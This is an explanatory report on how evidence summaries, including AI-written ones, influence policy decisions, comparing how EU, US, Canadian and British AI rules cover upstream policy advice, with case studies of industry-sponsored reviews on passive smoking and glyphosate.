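# How AI-written research summaries and policy advice influence government decisions

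## How a summary of evidence shapes a decision

Governments use research to decide which medicines to license and which social programmes to fund. No minister or official can read all the studies on such a question, so they rely on summaries. A good summary depends on evidence synthesis, which means finding, appraising and combining the studies on one question. The most thorough form is the systematic review, which follows a stated method to find, select and appraise every relevant study. Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of several studies into one estimate. AI now does part of this work, mainly through large language models ("models" for short), which are trained on text and produce text in reply to instructions.

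The World Health Organization used dozens of systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international non-profit network, in its guidelines on malaria and breastfeeding and its list of essential medicines, according to the *Introduction* to Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024). In some fields the law also relies on such reviews, and *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), another chapter of the handbook, gives drug licensing and insurance coverage as examples.

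The people who write a summary usually have no power to make decisions, but they can have upstream influence, which is an effect on a decision through evidence, summaries or options prepared beforehand. This differs from deciding a case. An official who refuses a family's grant application decides a case, and a computer program that scores the application helps to decide it. Whoever summarised the research behind the grant scheme never saw the application, but may have determined whether the scheme exists.

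### From the question to the decision

Take an invented example. Ten studies, all equally precise, have measured the effect of a parenting programme on a common scale. Four found an effect of 0.40, three found 0.20 and three found 0.00. A ministry funds programmes whose average effect is above 0.30. In a meta-analysis more precise results get more weight, as Cochrane explains in its handbook, but here precision is equal and the plain average will do:

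(4 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.00) ÷ 10 = 0.22

On the full evidence, then, the ministry should turn the programme down.

Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022), a set of training slides, lists ten steps in a review alone. A less detailed list that continues to the decision has nine: framing the question, searching, screening, extracting data, appraising quality, combining results, writing the brief, listing options and deciding. Someone makes a choice at each step, and it can change the outcome even if every written sentence is true.

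Framing means settling which people the question concerns, what the alternative to the programme is, and which outcomes count. Whether the programme makes parents more confident and whether it keeps children out of care can have different answers, and the ministry will see the answer to whichever question the reviewers picked. Cochrane wants its reviewers to plan in advance how they will group populations, interventions and outcomes, as McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2023) set out in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*. Lasserson and colleagues warn that people who already know the studies may unintentionally fit the question to them.

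The reviewers next choose which databases, languages and years to search. Their results may be skewed by publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish studies with favourable results more often than others. Suppose that the three studies with no effect exist only as unpublished reports, and that the reviewers search only journals. They find the other seven studies, whose average is 2.2 ÷ 7, or about 0.31, which puts the programme above the ministry's line. If the search had missed only two of the three, the average would have been 0.275 and the answer would still have been no. Missing studies can therefore change the decision even when the reviewers describe their search honestly and report every figure correctly.

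During screening, reviewers decide which of the records they have found to keep, and they discard most after a quick look. Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues (2019), in *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices*, compared two drugs for alcohol problems. Their search produced 2,001 citations, and they kept 151 for a full reading after reading titles and abstracts. The usual measure of a screening method is its sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that it keeps. In the invented example, a screener who drops the three null studies has a sensitivity of 70%. So does a screener who drops the three studies with an effect of 0.20, but then the average barely moves, from 0.22 to 0.23. The harm therefore depends less on how many studies are lost than on whether the lost studies have similar results.

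Reviewers then extract data, which takes some judgement because one trial may report the same thing in several ways. Palpacuer and colleagues set an order of preference for measures of how much people drank: total consumption first, then drinks per day, then two further measures. A different order would have given them different but still accurate numbers from the same papers. The choice of outcome can also exclude trials altogether. Of the 51 trials of the drug naltrexone, 21 had no usable figure for how much alcohol people drank.

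To appraise quality, reviewers judge how far each study's design could have produced a misleading result, and they may leave out the studies they trust least. If the three null studies fail the reviewers' standard, the average is 0.31 again, but this time the omission looks rigorous. Someone who reads only the finished review will find it hard to tell whether it was, which is one reason Cochrane requires reviewers to fix their criteria before they start.

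To combine results, reviewers choose a statistical model and decide which studies belong in the same calculation. Palpacuer and colleagues measured how much these choices can change the result. No trial had compared nalmefene and naltrexone head to head, so they compared the drugs indirectly, through 60 trials against placebo. They listed twelve choices a reviewer would have to make, such as whether to include unpublished trials or trials shorter than twelve weeks. Ten of the choices had two options and two had three, which gives 2¹⁰ × 3² = 9,216 ways to do the meta-analysis, and they ran all of them. The effect ranged from −0.29, in favour of nalmefene, at the 1st percentile to 0.29, in favour of naltrexone, at the 99th. Statistically significant results favoured nalmefene in 425 analyses and naltrexone in 616.

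The other 8,175 analyses, almost nine in ten, showed no significant difference, and the median was close to zero. Anyone who saw the whole set would conclude that the evidence does not show a difference between the drugs. But a health authority normally sees only one or two analyses, and here it could have seen two that disagreed. One, funded by the manufacturer of nalmefene, found an advantage for nalmefene, while an earlier one by Palpacuer's team found none. Indirect comparisons are probably more fragile than most meta-analyses, so this spread should not be taken as typical.

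Cochrane's main defence against bias is to have reviewers write down their methods before they know the results, and to have at least two people select studies and extract data independently. These rules don't cover the policy brief written after the review.

A brief has to be short, so its writer must choose which findings to include. Even Cochrane's own summary tables are limited to seven outcomes, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. "Seven of the ten studies found a benefit" and "the average effect falls short of the funding threshold" are both true of the invented programme, but a minister would act differently on the two. Summaries can also mislead in subtler ways. According to Cochrane's standards for conducting reviews, review authors commonly mistake a lack of evidence that something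 works for evidence that it does not work. Experts may also fail to say how strong the evidence is, which leaves decision makers to guess, according to *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article on expert advice in Issues in Science and Technology.

The list of options narrows the decision further. If the choice is between funding the programme nationally and doing nothing, an average of 0.31 makes national funding look like the obvious choice. Officials might have preferred a third option, such as paying for a larger trial in two regions first, if it had been on the list.

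In the invented ministry, the minister compares 0.31 with 0.30 and approves the programme. Officials then check thousands of applications from local councils against the scheme's rules and decide each one correctly. An auditor who examines any single grant file will find nothing wrong with it. A council that appeals against a refusal can argue about its own application, but the file does not contain the three missing studies.

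### One review, many decisions

Under the Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018, the US federal government reimburses states for services that keep children out of foster care, provided that a public clearinghouse has reviewed the research on the service and given it one of three passing ratings. At least half of the money must go to services with the top rating, "well-supported", which only about a fifth of programmes have. A contractor reviews the research, following a handbook. In *The Statute Provides More Flexibility for Review*, a brief from the US health department, Abbott, Allen and colleagues (2026) found that the handbook excludes studies by publication date, document type, public availability and language, although the statute sets none of these limits. The date limit may have disadvantaged some programmes whose main trials finished before 1990.

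These are choices about searching and screening, like those in the invented example, and they affect what 52 states, territories and tribes with approved plans can claim for. A change to the rules affects all of them too. The handbook generally excludes services that consist of medication, but in February 2026 three medicines for opioid addiction received the top rating through a fast-track review that relied on their existing approval as drugs. The handbook's other limits should not be read as mistakes. Abbott and colleagues, who want more programmes to qualify, call the gap "potential" and note that several of the stricter standards match those of other federal clearinghouses. The reviewers also restricted publications partly to get through more programmes, faster.

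A passing rating makes a programme eligible for funding but does not compel anyone to seek it. Oberlander, Allen and Benton (2026) report in *Title IV-E Prevention Services Make Up Less Than Two Percent* that the clearinghouse had given passing ratings to 95 programmes by December 2025, but only 28% of them featured in any approved plan. As of the 2023 financial year, 60% of the jurisdictions had never claimed any prevention money.

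Where no rule ties funding to evidence, the effect of a summary is harder to predict. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were told about research showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes are cheap and effective. This raised the probability that a municipality would adopt the letters by 10 percentage points, which is direct evidence that a summary of research can change policy. The mayors also gave more weight to larger studies but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, which suggests that few would have objected to a summary that left out where the research took place.

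American cities look less responsive. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 cities that had tested changes to their letters and other messages in 73 randomised trials. The cities adopted the tested version in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones. Adoption was more likely when the city had already been sending that kind of message before the trial. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos attribute this largely to organisational inertia. The two findings are compatible, since news of a good result can sway some officials while habit holds back many others. Together with the foster-care example, they suggest that upstream influence is strongest where a rule turns a rating or an average directly into money, because officials then have less room to ignore or doubt the summary.

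### Where AI enters the chain

AI can now take part in nearly every step of policymaking. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*, divide the process into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting, and see a use for models in all four. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, adds sorting public consultation responses and simulating a policy's effects. Much of the appeal is speed. A full Cochrane review often takes more than two years from the publication of its plan, and Cumpston and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers often need an answer much sooner. The OECD found that AI use in policy evaluation was still limited, but expected "deep research" tools, which break a question into parts and write a report on the available evidence, to automate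 a large part of reviewing. A researcher who used to write a few reviews from scratch might then check and build on dozens generated by AI.

A systematic review is supposed to follow a stated method that another team could repeat. A model may give different answers to the same request, as Fourie and colleagues explain, because it draws on chance. It builds its answer one word fragment at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next fragment and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Fourie and colleagues also warn that the output is plausible but not necessarily correct, and that it will largely lack whatever the training text lacked. If several ministries use the same model, the same gap in the evidence could appear in briefs from each of them.

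Filgueiras, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2025), argues that AI in government changes how policymakers build their knowledge more than it transfers policy to machines, and that it alters the options people choose between. But most rules on government AI are decision-level rules, which apply only when a system makes, or helps to make, a decision about a particular person or case. In the invented ministry, such a rule would cover a program that ranked the councils' applications, but not a model that had discarded three studies two years before the first council applied. The search, the screening and the brief could therefore go unchecked.

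## What the rules on AI decisions cover and leave out

Every rule on AI has a trigger, the words that determine which systems or uses the rule covers. Two examples from an invented benefits ministry help compare these triggers. In the first, an AI system refuses a woman's claim for disability benefit. In the second, a model summarises the research on which health conditions keep people out of work, and officials rely on the summary when they write the eligibility rule for all claimants.

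### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Providers must ensure that these systems are accurate and that people can oversee them. Some organisations must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use these systems, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains.

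Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk only if it is a safety component of a regulated product, which a research summary is not, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and "administration of justice and democratic processes". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a use that is not on it does not count as high-risk, however much harm it could do.

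Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose model as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed high-risk uses. A ministry that summarises research with such a model might then be using a high-risk system, but only because someone else could use the same model to assess benefit claims. The safeguards would mainly address the risk to those claimants, and they would not apply to a tool sold only for literature reviews.

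Even a listed use may be exempt under Article 6(3) of the Act if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or performs a preparatory task. Preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking documents, come before the assessment itself and should have very little effect on it. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Where several AI tools work together, the European Commission would look at whether their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". If they do, no single tool can be exempt on its own.

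In the Commission's examples on benefits, a chatbot is high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim, but a tool that only supplies general references to the relevant law may be exempt. A tool that summarises a claimant's medical reports is exempt if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the original reports before deciding. Few ministers could check a summary of several hundred studies this way.

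The Commission would refuse the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to a system that labels the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful", or that hides some of them, because this involves a judgement about their value. Screening studies for a systematic review involves the same kind of judgement, but a tool that does this for a ministry needs no exemption, because that use is not on the list.

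The draft also shows how the Commission would distinguish policy from individual cases. A system that analyses past document fraud to guide staffing at the border would be out of scope unless officials later used the same patterns to sort named travellers.

None of this is binding yet. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. As of early December it had not issued the final version, which is due by August 2027. The final guidelines will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to European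 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). When that briefing was last updated, in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. The deadline for systems that public authorities were already using is August 2030.

### Why courts are on the list and ministries are not

Annex III of the EU AI Act treats one kind of research as high-risk. Its point 8(a) covers AI that helps a "judicial authority" with "researching and interpreting facts and the law", or with working out how the law applies to a case. The European Commission reads these as alternatives, so a system that helps with research is covered even if it doesn't recommend a ruling. Here, EU lawmakers chose to regulate AI's influence on the material that judges work from, to address bias, error and opacity in it.

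The Commission would still not classify ordinary search tools as high-risk. These include databases that find judgments by keyword and public case-law databases that summarise their search results. A system becomes high-risk when it picks out precedents because they fit the facts of a case, or draws legal conclusions from several sources. A transcription tool is out of scope, but it may come into scope if it also selects the key arguments from a hearing.

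A court-appointed expert can count as acting on the court's behalf. If a court asks a disability specialist to report on one claimant, and the specialist uses an AI tool built for such reports, the tool may well be high-risk. If a ministry asks the same specialist to review the research on disability in general, and the specialist uses a tool built for such reviews, that tool is not high-risk.

The term "judicial authority" cannot be read broadly enough to cover ministries. The Commission excludes competition and data protection authorities when they act as administrative bodies, and courts when they do administrative work. It also cites a Court of Justice ruling on arrest warrants that distinguishes judicial authorities from "ministries or police services which are part of the executive".

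No other entry in Annex III gives ministries or legislatures a counterpart to point 8(a). The eighth area's name includes "democratic processes", but the only use listed under those words, point 8(b), is AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. Point 8(b) applies only when people are directly exposed to the output, so it excludes a tool that drafts slogans for a party to review or one that tracks the bills and amendments that politicians submit. The law enforcement section includes AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence, but only evidence about crimes. Point 5(a), on benefits, covers systems that assess whether a "natural person" is eligible. That would exclude a program that ranked local councils' applications for a grant, because a council is not a natural person.

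The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Policy advice might fit under the area covering democratic processes. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes.

Other parts of the Act apply more widely. Companies that provide general-purpose models have had to meet a separate set of duties since August 2025, whatever their customers do with the models. Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This could apply to a ministry's published evidence review, but not to an internal brief, which is not published. However, the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone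 takes editorial responsibility for it. Most ministries would say they meet both conditions for anything they publish.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects "concerning him or her" or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

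In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having a person sign whatever the computer proposes. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which then declined to explain in detail how it had worked out the person's score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

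The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the bank that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had not made a decision.

This reasoning does not bring a summary of research under Article 22, even if a ministry draws strongly on it to write a rule and every claimant loses money as a result. The score was about one person, and SCHUFA had calculated it from data about that person. A summary of research on disability and work need not contain any data about the claimants whom the rule will affect. It also has legal effects for them only after the ministry has written the rule and someone has applied it.

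### Rules in the United States, Canada and Britain

The main US rules on federal agencies' use of AI are in the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For these "high-impact" uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal.

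This trigger can cover more than decisions about one person. The memo's definition includes effects on human health and safety, so it would seem to apply if an agency set a national limit on a chemical mainly on the strength of an AI system's output. The words "principal basis" make this harder to establish, because an agency normally has several grounds for a rule and can cite its own scientists' judgement, public comments and the text of the statute. A summary could leave out the decisive studies and still be only one of those grounds. Separate US rules require the models that agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, but a neutral model can also miss studies.

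Agencies must also publish an inventory of how they use AI, from which outsiders might at least learn that a summary involved a model. But the executive order that set up the inventory in 2020 excluded AI research and development, along with AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. The first exclusion seems meant for work to develop AI, although an agency could stretch it to cover a model that reviews scientific papers. The second looks more dated, because the AI in a word processor mostly corrected spelling and grammar in 2020 and can now summarise a folder of studies.

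Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, applies earlier in the decision process than the GDPR appears to from its wording. Since a revision in 2023, it has covered systems used to make an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client". A system that scores or sorts applications makes a related assessment, so the directive applies even when an official makes the final decision. "Client" includes businesses as well as individuals.

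Before using an AI system to help make decisions about clients, a Canadian department must complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and higher levels carry more duties. At the two highest, a person must make the final decision. The assessment covers effects on communities and ecosystems as well as individuals. But it is not required for a model that reviews evidence for a new policy, because that model does not help make a decision about a client.

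Of these rules, Britain's has the broadest test for what it covers. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to tools that have "significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect", as well as those that interact directly with the public. The government's guidance includes effects on groups and on eligibility for a programme, not just decisions about individuals. Government policy, not law, has required central departments to follow the standard since 2024.

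The duty is much lighter than the others. The department publishes a record that describes the tool, its purpose, its data, its risks and people's role in the process. The standard does not require the department to test whether the tool works, or to stop using it if it doesn't. The record also describes the tool in general, not each use of it, so a reader may learn that a department has software for summarising research, but not which minister relied on it or for which rule.

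### The refused claim and the eligibility rule

The rules apply very differently to the two uses in the benefits ministry. The table shows how they would apply if each one governed the ministry and were already in force.

| Rule | What triggers it | AI refuses one benefit claim | AI summarises research for the eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A use listed in Annex III | Yes, under point 5(a) | No |
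| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision "based solely on automated processing" | Yes | No |
| US memo M-25-21 | AI output as "a principal basis" | Yes | Probably not |
| Canadian directive | A decision or "related assessment about a client" | Yes | No |
| British transparency standard | "Significant influence" on a process with public effect | Yes, but only a public record | Probably, but only a public record |

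Most of the rules would still cover the first use if the system only recommended a refusal and an official decided whether to accept it. The AI Act would still apply, because the European Commission would classify a system by its purpose and not by whether a person is involved. The Canadian directive would also apply, as would the US memo if the recommendation were the principal basis for the official's decision. Whether the GDPR's rule applied would depend on how strongly the official relied on the recommendation, and SCHUFA suggests that a routine signature would not be enough to avoid it.

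Nearly all of these rules leave out the second use, however little the officials do themselves. If they copied the model's summary into the brief unread and the minister adopted its suggested cut-off the same afternoon, the US memo might apply, because the summary would have become the principal basis for the rule. The case for a British record would also be stronger, though a department might doubt even that if an official had used a general chatbot once and there was no special tool to describe. Nothing else would change under the other rules.

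When the ministry later refuses the woman's claim, the AI Act requires it to explain, if she asks, what part the high-risk system played in the decision. The ministry can truthfully answer that the system compared her condition with the eligibility rule and classed her as ineligible, without explaining how the rule was made.

### The case for leaving policy advice out

The strongest reason for the gap is proportionality. Officials search for, read and summarise documents all day, and an increasing share of that work involves an AI model. If every AI summary that reached a minister required an impact assessment, the duty would cover much of the government's ordinary office work. The European Commission defends its short list as a way to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" on most systems. A refusal also immediately harms someone who may be poor or ill, while a summary causes harm only after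 it persuades someone.

Some invented figures help to test this. Suppose that the ministry receives 200,000 claims a year and that its AI system wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 4,000. Half of these people appeal and win, which leaves 2,000 without money they should have had. Now suppose that a faulty summary could lead the ministry to write a rule that wrongly excludes 5% of claimants, or 10,000 people. None of them can win an ordinary appeal, because officials have applied the rule correctly. For the expected harm to be equal, the summary would have to be both wrong and decisive one time in five:

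0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000

That figure is high for a single brief, since even the accurate summary given to Brazilian mayors raised adoption by only 10 percentage points. Based on these numbers, legislators were right to start with refusals.

The same calculation does not justify having no duty at all. If the summary is wrong and decisive only one time in fifty, the expected number of people wrongly excluded is still 200 a year for as long as the rule lasts. The balance also changes where a rating leads directly to money, as in the US foster-care programme, because the risk then depends almost entirely on how often the rating is wrong. A proportionate approach would therefore place lighter duties on most summaries and heavier ones on a few. Of the rules compared here, only the British standard comes close to setting the lighter duties, and none was written to set the heavier ones.

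Defenders of the gap can also say that policy has its own protections. A claimant faces the ministry alone, but opposition parties, journalists, charities, respondents to a public consultation and the courts may all scrutinise a proposed rule. This is true of controversial proposals. If a government wanted to remove a benefit from everyone with depression, psychiatrists would check its evidence within days and might notice that their own studies were missing.

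Much policy attracts less attention. Few people outside a ministry will ask why the qualifying period for a benefit is six months and not four. Officials usually consult after they have settled on a draft, and respondents can only criticise the evidence they see. Debate is more likely to expose a weak argument or an unpopular aim than a missing study.

Courts are an even more limited check. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so they cannot overturn a benefit rule written into one. Judges there can review rules that ministers make, and US courts examine the reasons that federal agencies give, but both tend to defer to officials on technical questions. Someone who already suspects that the evidence was wrong must also bring the case, and the woman who lost her benefit has little reason to suspect this.

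Another problem with this defence is that it would also apply to courts. A judge hears opposing sides who have read the same file and have every reason to point out a missing precedent. The judge then gives written reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. Ministerial briefs rarely get such close scrutiny. EU lawmakers still classified AI research for judges as high-risk, so outside scrutiny cannot be the reason for treating the two differently.

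A better explanation is whose rights are at stake. The Act's recital on courts refers to the rights to a fair trial and to an effective remedy, which belong to the person before the judge. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law, also uses individuals as its example when it warns that it may be hard to tell whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. No one has a comparable right to complete research behind a general rule. The distinction is legally coherent, but who can complain has no bearing on whether AI does more reliable research for a minister than for a judge.

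## Passive smoking and glyphosate: reviews written by interested parties

Companies influenced research summaries long before AI could write them. A manufacturer can pay scientists to review the evidence on its product, or draft the review itself and ask scientists to sign it. Officials may mistake either kind of review for independent advice.

### The 106 reviews of passive smoking

By the 1990s scientists had published many reviews of whether breathing other people's tobacco smoke is harmful, and their conclusions differed. To find out why, Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings for reviews published from 1980 to 1995, and found 106. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study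 was testing. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the author had received industry funding or taken part in activities the industry sponsored.

Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Affiliated authors wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews (13%) by other authors.

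Barnes and Bero then controlled for the quality of each review, its topic, its year and whether it had gone through peer review. Affiliation was the only factor that still predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not, so the ratio before these adjustments was:

(29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65) ≈ 94

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure was very wide (16.4 to 476.5) because few affiliated authors had reached any other conclusion, but even the lower end is a strong association.

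BMJ's news item on the study, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That confuses odds with probability. The probability was about seven times as high, at 94% compared with 13%.

The study cannot show whether the industry's money changed scientists' minds or whether the industry chose scientists who already doubted the harm. Either way, an official trying to judge the balance of expert opinion would have seen the share of reviews finding no harm rise from about one in eight to more than one in three once those by affiliated authors were included. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them, so the official would have had trouble telling which ones had industry ties.

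### How the same studies supported both answers

Few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so most authors could choose which studies to discuss and how much weight to give each. A review of passive smoking could also easily find no effect. *Effect of passive smoking on health*, a 2003 BMJ editorial, explains that the risk to any one person is small, so only very large studies can detect it, and that meta-analysis was therefore important in establishing the harm.

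Suppose 25 equally precise studies each find that passive smoking raises the risk of a disease by 25%, with a confidence interval from 16% lower to 85% higher. A reviewer who considers each study separately can truthfully write that none found a statistically significant risk. A second reviewer who combines them gets the same estimate, but the margin of error shrinks by a factor of √25, or 5, on the logarithmic scale used for such ratios. The interval then runs from 16% to 35% higher, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The first reviewer has treated a lack of evidence as evidence of no harm, a mistake Cochrane warns against.

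Reviewers can still disagree about which studies to combine. According to the BMJ editorial, one controversy in the meta-analyses concerned a tobacco-industry-funded analysis of American Cancer Society data.

### A safety review that Monsanto helped to write

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. Monsanto, an American company that Bayer bought in 2018, first sold it as Roundup in 1974. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of its safety by the pathologist Gary Williams and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup, in normal use, "does not pose a health risk to humans".

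In 2017, a lawsuit over whether glyphosate had caused people's cancer made internal Monsanto emails public. In one email, William Heydens, a Monsanto executive, discussed a new paper with outside scientists and suggested saving money by having the company write it, while the scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), Heydens added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way. In other emails, employees praised one another for their work on the manuscript, including "writing" it.

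The published review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" and named "key personnel at Monsanto who provided scientific support". Bayer maintains that this acknowledgement was adequate and that the staff did not do enough to count as authors. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. The emails are still hard to dismiss, because Heydens was writing to colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but they do not show how much of the text each person wrote.

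### How it stayed in use for 25 years

In a 2025 study, Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in science and society, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, traced the review's later use. They explain in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that the review was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate, and that the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its questionable origins. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used the review to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and told readers that such reviews "provide the most credible and reliable sources of information". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service cited it without any warning even after 2017.

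Part of the explanation is that the review described unpublished company studies. Readers could not consult the originals, so they had to cite the review to refer to that evidence. Each citation made the review look better established. On Wikipedia, several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out. Those who wanted to keep the review as a source argued that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it. Developers have since trained many AI models on Wikipedia.

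The journal was slow to act. Critics wrote to its publisher, Elsevier, about conflicts of interest at the journal as early as 2002, according to TerraDaily. In 2018, three later papers by Williams on glyphosate received long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's role, but the 2000 review was not corrected. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, told Retraction Watch that he had received no direct complaint about the review until Kaurov and Oreskes wrote in July 2025. He blamed "two parallel information streams not connecting earlier".

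These citations do not prove that the review changed any decision to license glyphosate. Pesticide regulators receive and assess the manufacturers' original studies. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that its assessment would have been the same even if Monsanto had ghostwritten the review, and that its experts had known about the authors' ties to the company. The evidence of influence is stronger for official guidance and public information, whose writers and readers seldom see the original studies.

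### The retraction and the case against it

Van den Berg investigated for about a month and retracted the review in late 2025, mainly because Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write it without being listed as authors. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that Van den Berg also noted that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto and had based their conclusions about cancer only on the company's unpublished studies, although other long-term studies existed. Van den Berg took no position in the retraction on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

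In 2026 a group of 66 researchers called for the journal to reverse the retraction. A funder's involvement does not make a finding false. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues point out in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg did not identify a scientific error. They argue that Monsanto could not have shared the missing studies because they belonged to its competitors, and that the review had disclosed this limit. Regulators who later saw all the studies came to similar conclusions.

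That last point is the most persuasive, though some of its support is weaker than it looks. The group cites a 2015 review led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, with a Monsanto employee as a named co-author. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher is investigating this review and a 2013 paper by two other scientists. Researchers on both papers deny the claims. The group also cites a 2016 paper led by Williams, which its journal corrected two years later. The regulators' own assessments are better evidence because their staff could examine the underlying data.

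Whether glyphosate causes cancer was still disputed in December 2026 (PBS News, *Does this weed killer cause cancer?*, 2026). The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while regulators in the United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan consider it unlikely to cause cancer. The agency and the regulators partly asked different questions, according to FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026). The agency asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, while regulators asked whether it is likely to at realistic doses. The agency used only public data, while regulators also used companies' confidential studies.

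Reviewers also chose different comparisons. A 2019 meta-analysis that focused on the people most heavily exposed to glyphosate found a 41% higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. But a study that followed more than 54,000 pesticide applicators found no association with any type of cancer.

In November 2026 scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released new reviews of the same literature. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) says they reported a "positive association" with blood cancers. The scientists also wrote that they could not reasonably rule out chance, which *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026), by the blogger Health Nerd, treats as the main finding. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological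 Diversity, presents the reviews as a clear rebuke to regulators. Governments can be interested parties too. The US health department requested the review of human studies, and its head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., once represented cancer patients suing Monsanto.

### What a sponsored conclusion is worth

Borgert and colleagues are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate is dangerous. But their argument does not restore the review's value as independent evidence, which depends on whether its writers would have reported a danger if they had found one.

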